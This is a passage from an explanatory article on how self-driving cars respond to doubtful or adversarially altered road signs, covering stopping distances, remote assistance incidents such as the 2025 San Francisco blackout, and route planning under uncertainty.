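An attacker can make a sign seem more or less restrictive than it is. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* includes tests that turned speed signs into the lowest limit, speed signs into the highest limit, and stop signs into speed limits. Under this policy, the last two attacks would have no effect unless a second source confirmed the false reading. The first would work at once and slow the car down for no reason, so the policy limits an attacker to the less dangerous option but does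 not prevent it.

The same method can work for signs that affect the route, where neither reading may be stricter. If a damaged sign could mean "no left turn" or "no right turn", driving straight on is legal under both readings if the junction has a road ahead. The route planner can then look for a new route. But if the sign is a blue disc whose arrow could require a left or a right turn, no manoeuvre satisfies both readings. A repaired image would show one clean arrow with about an even chance of being right, so the car would need the map, other traffic or remote assistance to decide.

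## What the vehicle does in the seconds before the sign

A car can choose a manoeuvre that is legal under every plausible reading of a sign only while it has enough road left to complete the manoeuvre. Most of its responses take seconds, but an answer from remote staff can take many minutes if hundreds of cars ask at once, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

### How much road a stop needs

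A car that travels at speed *v*, reacts after time *t* and then brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*).

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that brakes at 3 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 46 metres to stop, 14 metres before the brakes act and 32 metres while braking. The one-second delay is an assumption, and it has to cover the final checks on the sign, the decision and the brakes' response. A detector that compares ten camera frames uses a third of that second.

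| Speed | Ordinary braking (3 m/s²) | Hard braking (7 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 46 m | 28 m |
| 80 km/h | 105 m | 57 m |
| 100 km/h | 156 m | 83 m |

If the camera can first read a sign from 50 metres, a car at 50 km/h has only 4 metres to spare, about 0.3 seconds of driving. At 80 km/h the car cannot stop in time, even with hard braking. On faster roads it therefore depends on its map to locate a stop sign before the camera can read it.

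The later the doubt arises, the harder the car has to brake. These figures are for 50 km/h and the same one-second delay:

| Distance to the line | Braking needed to stop there | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 3.0 m/s² | Ordinary stop |
| 40 m | 3.7 m/s² | Firm stop |
| 30 m | 6.0 m/s² | Hard stop |
| 25 m | 8.7 m/s² | Emergency stop, dry road only |
| 20 m | 15.8 m/s² | Impossible |

In the last row, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² still crosses the line at about 35 km/h and stops 6 metres beyond it, where crossing traffic may hit it. If the car's other sensors show that the junction is clear, it may be better to drive through.

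Hard braking also endangers whoever is behind. Suppose the driver behind is also travelling at 50 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s². To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of about 6 metres if the first car brakes at an ordinary 3 m/s², about 19 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s², and about 23 metres at 8 m/s². Someone following one second behind leaves 14 metres, which is enough only at 3 m/s². The car can measure the gap behind it, so the behaviour planner can weigh a likely rear-end collision against the risk of passing the sign.

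The car can begin an ordinary stop as soon as a sign looks suspect and release the brakes if the sign proves reliable. Braking at 3 m/s² for 1.5 seconds slows it from 50 to about 34 km/h and gives a 30-frame-per-second camera time to take 45 more images. If the sign turns out to be harmless and the car speeds up again at 1.5 m/s², it loses about 0.7 seconds. Because the delay is so short, a detector that triggers only this response can have a fairly high false alarm rate.

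### What each response costs

| Response | When it fits | Time | Whom it endangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the stricter reading | The stricter reading leaves a legal way ahead | Little or none | Faster traffic behind, if the speed is much too low |
| Slow down | The sign may become clearer closer up | About a second lost | The same, but less |
| Stop at the line | The sign may be a stop, yield or no-entry sign | About 6 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, then a few to look | Traffic behind, if the stop is late |
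| Pull over | The car has no way to continue that it trusts | Depends on the nearest free space | Cyclists, people at the kerb, passengers who get out |
| Hand over to a driver | A driver is on board and the warning comes early | Several seconds | Everyone nearby, if the driver isn't ready |
| Ask remote staff | The car is slow or standing somewhere safe | Seconds, or minutes in a queue | Anyone stuck behind the car |

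Drivers expect cars to stop at junctions, so a stop at the line surprises few people even if the sign is fake. A car that stops in the middle of a block because its software detected a stop sign in a mural is much more likely to cause a collision. The sign's location therefore matters for choosing the response as well as for checking whether the sign is genuine.

For a single doubtful stop sign, pulling over is usually worse than stopping at the line, checking for traffic and continuing. The car first has to find a space, and if the nearest one is 100 metres ahead, getting there at 20 km/h takes 18 seconds. It may have to pass the sign and cross a cycle lane on the way. Pulling over suits a car that has stopped outside a possible closure and has no other road to take, or one whose cameras may be unreliable. If the car can turn off instead, it needs a detour, which the next section covers.

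### A stop sign in a simulator

Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how delayed detection affects braking. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they altered the surface of a stop sign with patterns from five published attacks. All five lowered the software's detection score, which was 75% for the normal sign. For the main test, they used the pattern that lowered the score most.

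The simulated car accelerated to 85 km/h and held that speed until the software detected the sign with enough confidence. It then braked at a constant rate. The software detected the altered sign later, so the car overran.

| Test | Where the car stopped |
|---|---|
| Normal sign | About 4 m before the sign |
| Altered sign, no defence | About 10 m past it |
| Altered sign, adjusted braking | About 7 m before it |
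| Altered sign, side camera | About 3 m before it |

The first defence, adjusted braking, estimates the distance to the sign from its height in the image. It then calculates the deceleration needed to stop in that distance, *v*² / (2*d*), and brakes at that rate. The second defence applies full braking as soon as a side camera detects the sign.

Both defences worked in this test, but the car had to brake very hard. In further tests on three simulated maps, with both running, it stopped in 2.55 to 2.75 seconds. From 85 km/h, that is an average deceleration of roughly 9 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. An ordinary stop from that speed takes about 117 metres, including the one-second delay, but with altered signs the car started braking only 26 to 38 metres away.

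Stopping from 85 km/h in the shortest of those distances, 25.6 metres, would take a deceleration of about 10.9 m/s², but the paper gives 9.81 m/s² as the most a typical car can safely apply. The car must have been travelling below 85 km/h in that run or have passed the sign. Romano Martinez and colleagues give neither its speed nor its final position, and they report no traffic behind it.

The study covers one type of sign in simulation. Both defences also work only if a camera eventually detects the sign, so they help when detection is late but not when the sign stays hidden.

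### Handing over to a driver

When a Level 3 vehicle prompts its driver to take over, the driver may be reading or watching a film. They have to look up, find the sign, work out what the problem is and take the controls.

The time a driver needs to take over varies a lot with the person and what they were doing. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres if the driver takes 5 seconds and 139 metres if the driver takes 10. Both distances are longer than the 46 metres of an ordinary stop, so a prompt that appears when the camera's reading of a sign first becomes uncertain will often come too late. The car has to slow or stop on its own while it waits for the driver.

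Handing control to the driver works better when the doubt is about something further ahead. If the map shows roadworks two kilometres away and the road authority's data contradicts it, a car travelling at 50 km/h can ask the driver to take over more than two minutes before it gets there. Handover also suits problems that affect many signs, such as snow, because one handover then covers the rest of the drive.

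A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over, so if it needs a person's judgement, it has to contact someone remotely.

### Asking someone at a distance

Remote staff can judge a strange scene better than the car can. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told U.S. Senator Edward Markey that its specialists advise on situations such as an unusual road closure. The truck follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo, a robotaxi company, wrote in the same set of letters that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including time to review the question.

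When a car requests help from remote staff, the radio link accounts for little of the wait. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 69 metres in the 5 seconds a person might need to look at the picture and answer. The car therefore has to start slowing when it sends the request, or stop before sending it. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers, which suggests that they often send requests early, as a precaution.

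Aurora says its truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody replies. Waymo says its cars look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection. The San Francisco blackout showed that slow replies can be a serious problem even when the connection works.

Remote staff can also give the wrong answer, as in a case that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January, when an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other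 vehicles, apparently all driven by humans, also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the findings are preliminary.

The car was right to stop, and the human agent's answer relaxed a rule the car was already obeying. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also raises the possibility that the agent had no U.S. driving licence or that a slow connection played a part. The agent was in Michigan, which makes a missing licence less likely, and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter when the bus was standing still. The agent may simply have misjudged the picture.

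The policy for reconstructed signs could also apply to remote answers. The car can act at once on an answer that tightens the rule, but an answer that relaxes it should need confirmation from another source, such as the car's own view of the stop arms. If the car is already stopped, getting a second agent's opinion might take only a few more seconds.

Remote driving is less common. Tesla, one of the seven companies Markey's office questioned, said its staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

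### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A dark light is a good test of how a car responds to missing information because the safe rule is simple. Drivers should treat the junction as a four-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so.

This worked for several hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says it detected the first failed lights around noon and had no notable problems in the first hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

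At some dark signals, however, the cars asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited. At about 5 PM requests rose far above normal and a backlog formed. Cars stood at dark junctions with their hazard lights on while traffic built up around them. At 5:46 PM Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and began parking its cars or returning them to its depots. At 8:24 PM Mawakana told the mayor that all the locations he had reported were clear. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

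Waymo reports that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the Commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, totaling at least 53 hours. Waymo says that some of these cars were stuck in ordinary congestion rather than at dark signals, and that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

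In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals, about 4% of the stops, which fits Waymo's figure. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm they did. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative told the Commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). That may be accurate, but a 40-minute delay to a single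 ambulance can be fatal.

City staff also struggled to reach the company. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, testified in March that a city employee spent nearly an hour on hold. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, says that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. The phone staff were apparently overloaded too, not just the remote staff who answered the cars.

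### Waymo's fix and its critics

Waymo said it set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about failed signals, so staff can act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

The second change deals with the cause of the backlog, which was that each car sent its question to a person separately, even though the fleet's combined reports were enough to answer it. If one signal appears dark among working ones, the car's camera might be faulty, so asking a person makes sense. When dozens of cars report dark signals in the same district, a camera fault is no longer a plausible explanation, and the company learns nothing new from further questions.

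Many signs could become doubtful at once, for instance in a snowstorm. A regional mark for snow would help less than one for dark traffic lights, because all dark lights call for the same response, while a snow-covered sign could be a speed limit or a turn ban. The car would need a good map to know which, and the company might have to suspend the service earlier.

Some early commentators suspected that the outage had cut the cars' mobile connections, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo later blamed the volume of requests from the cars. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. That fits the timeline, since problems with the requests began about an hour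 before the company suspended service. The cars' design also contributed, because they waited in the road for an answer.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the U.S. road safety regulator, said the San Francisco outage was not exceptional, since California often loses power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she calls for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Koopman worries about an earthquake, which could knock out signals, phone networks and roads at the same time.

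The most technical criticism is about what counts as a safe stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, may be closer to Level 3 than Level 4. Under the SAE and ISO definitions, a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition in its own lane, and Smith has long wanted a minimum standard for such stops. He also suspects that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests for help. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats every car as a separate case.

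A time limit on waiting for staff would solve part of this problem. Waymo says its cars waited until staff had dealt with their requests. A car at a dark signal could instead wait, say, 20 seconds for an answer, then proceed under the four-way-stop rule if the junction is clear, or turn off and park if it is not. A time limit would be riskier at a possible closure, where the car should stay out even if nobody replies.

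The fix did not solve the wider problem of cars stopping in the road. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars blocked intersections in San Francisco and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the cars blocked intersections again during floods in November, and the company paused its service in the city. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall the same month that covers, among other things, intersections where someone directs traffic by hand, as police had done during the blackout.

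### How many staff a shared doubt needs

Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office. The following numbers are illustrative, except for the fleet size, which is close to the 829 cars in the blackout area.

Suppose 800 cars each send a request every 10 minutes, and a staff member takes 30 seconds to answer each one. The resulting 80 requests a minute would keep 40 people busy all the time. Because requests arrive unevenly, 40 people would not be enough. With 45, the standard formula for queues with random arrivals (Erlang C) gives an average wait of about 2 seconds.

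Twenty staff are too few for 800 cars. They can answer 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only once every 20 minutes. If a car drives for 10 minutes between questions and the answer takes half a minute, it spends the other nine and a half minutes waiting for a staff member to be free. At any moment, about 400 cars would be standing still.

| Staff available | Average wait per question | Cars standing still |
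|---|---|---|
| 45 | About 2 seconds | About 40 |
| 20 | About 9.5 minutes | About 400 |

The real situation could be worse, since a stopped car holds up other robotaxis, which may then request help too. It could also be better, because cars often resolve the problem themselves and cancel their requests.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If 40 of them dealt with the 800 cars in this example, the other 30 could answer 60 requests a minute from the remaining 2,200 cars, or one per car every 37 minutes. That may be plenty on a normal day. But the 70 include people who handle collisions and emergency services, and staff need certification for each type of request, so not all of them could switch to traffic light questions.

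Reducing the number of questions is cheaper than hiring enough staff for the worst day, because those staff would have little to do the rest of the year. If a regional mark cut the rate from one question every 10 minutes to one every 40, 10 busy staff could do the work of 40. If a fleet's cars keep sending questions about the same damaged sign, staff should answer once and the company should pass the answer on to the rest of the fleet, with an expiry date in case the sign changes.

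### When stopping causes the harm

Stopping can leave a vehicle in danger. In November 2026, a Waymo car with two passengers stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down around it. The passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through a barrier and broke its rear window, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a regional news report that cites the local station CBS8. Nobody was hurt, and the reason for the stop was still under investigation.

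A car that stops whenever it is unsure will sometimes stop in a bad place. The map can mark places where it must not stop, such as level crossings, junctions and fire station exits. If the car becomes unsure in one of these places, it should clear the area before stopping. Before entering a level crossing, it should also check that it has room to leave on the other side. Someone could also trigger stops on purpose, which a later section covers.

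Pulling over can do harm too. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, which eventually led the company to shut down, according to Insurance Journal.

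Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to many faults, but here the car did so without identifying that a person was under it. In a later crash in Santa Monica, by contrast, a Waymo car hit a child at low speed and stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. The child walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent called the emergency services and only then directed the car to the kerb.

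After a collision, checking whether anyone is under the car before it moves is worth holding up traffic. A doubtful sign seldom involves that risk, so the same delay is harder to justify, and the car can normally pull over as soon as its sensors show a free path. If it has just hit something or lost sight of a nearby pedestrian, it should stay where it is until someone has looked underneath.

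## Planning another route when a sign cannot be trusted

A car that avoids a street because of a doubtful no-entry sign still has to reach its destination. Route planners routinely handle closed roads, and finding a way around one doubtful sign takes little computing. Deciding whether to leave the planned route is harder, because the sign may be fake and a detour has its own drawbacks and dangers.

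### Roads as a graph

A route planner stores the road network as a graph, in which each junction is a node and each stretch of road between two junctions is an edge with a weight, usually the travel time. In this example, a car at junction A is travelling to its destination, T.

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A to B | 1 |
| A to C | 2 |
| B to T | 2 |
| B to C | 3 |
| C to T | 3 |

Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard search method, repeatedly takes the unvisited junction nearest the start and checks the roads leading out of it. Here it starts at A and finds B at 1 minute and C at 2. From B it finds T at 3 minutes, and a slower way to C, which it discards. The route to T through C takes 5 minutes, so the best route is A–B–T.

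Suppose the road from B to T is closed. The planner sets its travel time to infinity and searches again. A car still at A goes through C and needs 5 minutes instead of 3. A car already at B has to go to C and then to T, which takes 6 minutes instead of 2. The closure delays the first car by 2 minutes and the second by 4, so learning about it early saves time.

Each road has a separate weight in each direction, and a one-way street has an infinite weight in the prohibited direction, so a no-entry sign changes only one weight. A turn ban is harder to represent because both roads stay open and only turning from one onto the other is illegal. Planners handle this with an expanded graph, in which each node is a stretch of road and each edge is a permitted turn.

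For a large network, planners do much of the computation in advance. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-phase method. The software first ranks all the junctions and removes them one by one from lowest to highest, adding shortcuts between the neighbours that remain. It then calculates the weight of each shortcut from the current road weights. To answer a request, it searches upwards through the ranking from both the start and the destination, and picks the meeting point that gives the route with the lowest total weight.

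The first preparatory phase depends only on the road layout, so the software has to repeat only the second after a closure. Turn bans slow both phases by much more than expected from the larger graph, although later improvements have reduced the slowdown.

A single car that cannot verify one sign may not have to repeat the second phase either. Bläsius and colleagues also describe a simpler search that uses the stored distances as estimates to guide it. This gives the right answer as long as the estimates are never too high. Closing a road never shortens a trip, so the old distances still meet that condition.

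### When the car cannot be sure that a road is open

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1991) introduced the Canadian Traveller's Problem in *Shortest paths without a map*. A driver has a complete road map, but snow may have blocked some roads, and the driver finds out whether a road is open only on reaching one end of it. They treat this as a game against an adversary who controls the weather and wants to make the driver's trip as long as possible compared with the shortest open route.

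Suppose that two separate 10-minute roads lead to the destination and that snow has blocked one of them just before its far end. A driver who picks the blocked road drives 10 minutes in, 10 back and 10 along the other road, which is three times the shortest trip. With *k* blockages this can happen *k* times, so no fixed strategy can guarantee better than 2*k* + 1 times the shortest route. A strategy that makes random choices can guarantee at best *k* + 1 times, according to *Optimal UGV-UAV Cooperative Partitioning and Inspection of Shortest Paths* (2026). Researchers are still refining these limits, for instance on grids of equal blocks in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (2026). But a guarantee of three times the shortest trip does little to help a vehicle decide whether to take a four-minute detour.

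A second version gives each road a known probability of being blocked and minimises the average cost. Researchers also call this a stochastic shortest path with recourse, where recourse means that the driver can change the plan on learning something new. If *X* is the cost of the next road and *w* the average remaining cost from a junction, then

*w*(*v*) = E[min over the next junctions *v′* of (*X* + *w*(*v′*))].

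In the small network, suppose the road from B to T is closed with probability *q* and the driver can tell on reaching B. The trip from B then takes an average of 2(1 − *q*) + 6*q*, or 2 + 4*q*, minutes. The whole trip through B averages 3 + 4*q* minutes, compared with 5 minutes through C, so B is the better choice if *q* is below 50%.

The minimum in the formula matters because a planner that replaces each uncertain travel time with its average can do exponentially worse than the best strategy, as Nikolova and Karger (2008) show in *Route Planning under Uncertainty*. Suppose ten parallel streets lead from a junction to the destination, and each takes either no time or one minute, with equal chances. A driver who sees all ten times on reaching the junction will almost always find a street that takes no time, so the average is about a thousandth of a minute. The averaging planner counts half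 a minute for every street, so it prefers a direct road that takes slightly less than half a minute, about 500 times as long as the best strategy takes on average.

A third approach is to find the fastest route that keeps the probability of entering a closed road below a limit, such as 1 in 100,000. *Multi-Robot Reliable Navigation in Uncertain Topological Environments with Graph Attention Networks* (2024) cites related work on a "robust" Canadian traveller problem for robots and on minimising the probability of delay. A strict limit makes the search harder because the planner must track both time and risk. It cannot discard a slow but safe partial route, since it may need the unused part of the risk limit later. A simpler method is to convert risk into minutes and add it to the travel time, so that an ordinary search works.

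These models do not cover the case where a car reaches a sign and still cannot tell whether it is genuine. In the first two, the driver finds out whether a road is blocked on reaching it, and the worst result is a wasted trip. A car that guesses wrong about a no-entry sign may meet oncoming traffic. The calculation for signs therefore needs a penalty for guessing wrong and another for checking the sign.

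### What a computer can work out for a whole city

The general problem is far too hard to solve for a city's road network. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that guaranteeing a given worst-case ratio is PSPACE-complete, so computing time is likely to grow very quickly with the number of uncertain roads. Fried, Shimony and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (2012) that minimizing the average travel cost is also PSPACE-complete, and even finding the best first move is that hard.

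The problem is hard because the driver has to take into account every road observed so far, and each uncertain road can be open, blocked or not yet seen. With 10 uncertain roads there are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, possible states of knowledge for each junction, and with 15 there are about 14 million. *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler's Problem* (Eyerich, Keller and Helmert, 2010) reports that earlier exact methods had not handled more than 15 uncertain roads.

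One approximate method simulates 10,000 possible trips before each decision, gradually concentrating on the promising ones. On artificial networks of 20, 50 and 100 junctions, its trips were 17% to 19% shorter than those of an "optimistic" driver, who assumes that every unknown road is open and replans after finding one blocked. Each decision took 0.26 seconds on the 20-junction networks and 2.87 seconds on the 100-junction networks. If the time grew in proportion to the number of junctions, a decision in a city with 100,000 junctions would take about 48 minutes. Today's computers are faster, but the method would probably still be too slow for a car to use on a whole city.

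Most of that saving would probably disappear on real roads. Any road in those tests could be blocked, with an average probability of one half. Eyerich and colleagues also ran a test on networks of 50 junctions, where they gave every road the same chance of being blocked.

| Chance that each road is blocked | Optimistic driver | Sampling method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 155.2 | 155.5 | None |
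| 30% | 216.9 | 211.4 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 298.9 | 278.5 | 6.8% |
| 60% | 302.4 | 281.6 | 6.9% |

The simple rule does just as well when one road in ten is blocked, and far fewer roads than that have a doubtful closure sign. The worst-case problem also becomes manageable when the number of blocked roads is fixed, according to *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024). With a single doubtful sign, the planner needs only a few ordinary searches, some with the road open and some with it closed. So a car can usually mark the road as closed in its own graph, search again, and use the rest of its computing time to decide what to do.

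### From a doubtful sign to a new route

The car first has to check whether its planned route uses any road or turn that the sign would forbid. The route planner can ignore a doubtful no-entry sign on a side street that the car was going to drive past.

If the sign does matter, the car finds the last junction where it can leave the planned route, which depends on its lane. A car travelling at 50 km/h that has to slow to 20 km/h for the turn needs about 41 metres, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 3 m/s². If it first has to change lane, which might take 4 seconds, it needs about 97 metres. If its camera reads the sign from 50 metres away, the car has room to turn only if it is already in the correct lane. Otherwise it has to use whatever exit its lane allows, or go straight on and turn at the next junction.

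The planner then looks for detours and scores each for time and danger. A human driver can generally manage any road that a navigation app suggests, but Motional's *Route planning for an autonomous vehicle*, a patent from a company that develops self-driving cars, points out that this may not be true of a self-driving car. It lists several things that can make a road unsuitable:

- an intersection too large for the sensors to see across after sunset
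- a junction with complicated merging
- a road that points the cameras at a low sun
- roadworks, accidents or a rough surface
- curves and slopes that block the view
- bad weather
- poor past performance there, either on the road or in simulation

Each extra sign on a detour is also another sign the car could misread. If the car misreads 2% of signs, it has an 11% chance of misreading at least one of six extra signs.

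To compare danger with delay, the planner needs a common unit. Suppose that the company counts a crash as 30,000 minutes of delay, and that a crossing into the setting sun has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, which is deliberately high. The crossing then adds 3 minutes to the score. At junction B, the planner might have these options:

| Detour | Extra time | Danger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
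| Join the same street one block further on | 1 min | Not scored | Excluded |
| Cross a fast road into the setting sun | 3 min | 3 min | 6 |
| Quiet streets through C | 4 min | About 0 | 4 |
| Main roads around the district | 6 min | About 0 | 6 |

The quickest detour may still take the car along the street behind a doubtful no-entry sign, in the forbidden direction, which is legal only if the sign is fake. A doubtful sign may also divert the car along a street that the map lists as one-way in the other direction, which is safe only if the sign is genuine. The planner can avoid both mistakes by searching a graph that contains only the roads and turns that are legal whether or not the sign is genuine. It should also doubt a diversion arrow beside a doubtful closure sign, because the same person may have put up both.

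Once the car has chosen a detour, it should stick with it. If two detours score nearly the same, small changes in traffic can make the planner switch back and forth between them, and repeated lane changes are dangerous. A simple rule is to switch only if the new route saves at least a minute and the car still has room to change lanes.

A car that treats one doubtful road as closed and replans can still drive in circles. If roadworks have closed every entrance to a district, it may try each entrance in turn. In theory, a car that remembers what it has found cannot do this forever. Eyerich and colleagues show that on a network of *N* junctions, a sensible driver needs at most *N*(*N* − 1)/2 moves between junctions. With 100 junctions that is 4,950 moves, so the car needs a stricter limit. It could, for example, ask remote staff for help or offer to drop the passenger off nearby once two doubtful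 signs have blocked the way to the same destination, or once it comes back to a junction for the second time.

A vehicle that sees two such signs also has reason to expect a third. The simplest models treat closures as independent, but a road crew or a snowstorm can affect several streets at once. Fried and colleagues also analyse dependent closures, a version of the problem that is no easier to solve.

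Finally, the car records which type of sign it doubted, where and when, and sets a time for the record to expire. *The Canadian Traveller Problem* (1991), by Bar-Noy and Schieber, includes a "recoverable" version in which a blocked road reopens after a set time. The expiry time for a doubted sign should depend on the cause of the doubt, because a parked lorry may hide a sign for ten minutes, while roadworks may last for days.

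Suppose a car is 95% sure that a temporary closure is genuine, and that such closures last 8 hours on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. The chance that the road is still closed after *t* hours is then 0.95 × e^(−*t*/8). In the example below, another look becomes worthwhile when this chance falls to 87.5%, after about 40 minutes, and the car can forget the closure when it falls to 0.1%, after about 55 hours. However, the car should keep a record at least until the end of the trip that created it, because it could otherwise return to the same sign and start again. If a sign may mark a permanent one-way street, the car should keep the record until someone has checked the sign.

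### One no-entry sign, worked through

The following numbers are illustrative. A car is at B, and an untrusted no-entry sign stands at the start of the road to T. The sign is genuine with probability *q*, which the car estimates from the map, road authorities and other vehicles. The detour through C takes 4 extra minutes. A perfect check, such as a clear answer from someone who knows the street, takes half a minute. Ignoring the sign carries no penalty if it is fake and a penalty of 500 minutes if it is genuine, equivalent to about a 1 in 60 chance of the crash valued above.

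The average costs of the three choices, in minutes, are:

- ignore the sign: 500*q*
- check, then take the detour if the sign is genuine: 0.5 + 4*q*
- take the detour at once: 4

Ignoring the sign has a lower expected loss than checking if 500*q* < 0.5 + 4*q*, which means *q* is below 0.5/496, or about 0.1%. Checking has a lower expected loss than the detour if 0.5 + 4*q* < 4, which means *q* is below 87.5%.

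| Chance that the sign is genuine | Ignore | Check | Detour | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 | Ignore |
| 1% | 5 | 0.54 | 4 | Check |
| 10% | 50 | 0.90 | 4 | Check |
| 69% | 345 | 3.26 | 4 | Check |
| 95% | 475 | 4.30 | 4 | Detour |

The 69% comes from the earlier example, in which a detector flagged the sign and the map contradicted it. Even then, ignoring the sign would be by far the worst choice. A car will rarely have enough evidence to bring *q* below 0.1%, so in practice it must choose between checking and detouring.

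A planner that simply adds the average harm to the road's travel time makes the mistake that Nikolova and Karger describe. At *q* = 1%, it would add 5 minutes to the direct road and choose the 4-minute detour, although a check would take about half a minute.

The 500 minutes is the most arbitrary figure, but it has little effect on the result. With 5,000 minutes, the car should ignore the sign only below 0.01%, and with 50 minutes, below about 1%. The upper threshold stays at 87.5% in each case because it depends only on how long the check and the detour take. If the check takes 2 minutes, the upper threshold falls to 50%. If remote staff are overloaded and an answer takes 9.5 minutes, as in the earlier queue example, checking is never worthwhile.

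Errors in the check matter much more. If the check wrongly clears 1% of genuine signs and the car then drives in, the average cost of checking rises from 0.5 + 4*q* to about 0.5 + 9*q*, and the upper threshold falls from 87.5% to about 39%. For the sign with *q* = 69%, checking is then better than the detour only if the check wrongly clears fewer than about 1 in 460 genuine signs. Remote staff looking hurriedly at a camera image may not be that reliable.

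The best choice also changes if the car receives information about the sign earlier. At A, taking the route through C adds 2 minutes. Going on to B and checking the sign there adds 0.5 + 4*q* minutes on average, so the car should turn off at A if *q* is above 37.5%. A planner that always waits until the last possible junction to decide would miss this option.

### When the check comes too late

A half-minute check takes longer than the few seconds the car has before it reaches the sign. The car can stop at the line and wait for the answer, but this holds up the traffic behind it. With five cars waiting behind it, the total delay, including its own, is 3 minutes, and the check is worthwhile only if *q* is below 25%. With seven or more cars waiting, the check isn't worthwhile whatever the value of *q*.

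If the car cannot stop safely to check the sign, it must either ignore the sign or take the detour. Ignoring the sign has a cost of 500*q* and the detour has a cost of 4, so the detour is better whenever *q* is above 0.8%. Without the check, the car is more cautious over most of the range of *q*, but between 0.1% and 0.8% it ignores a sign it would otherwise have checked. A company may not accept that and could require the car to obey any sign it cannot check.

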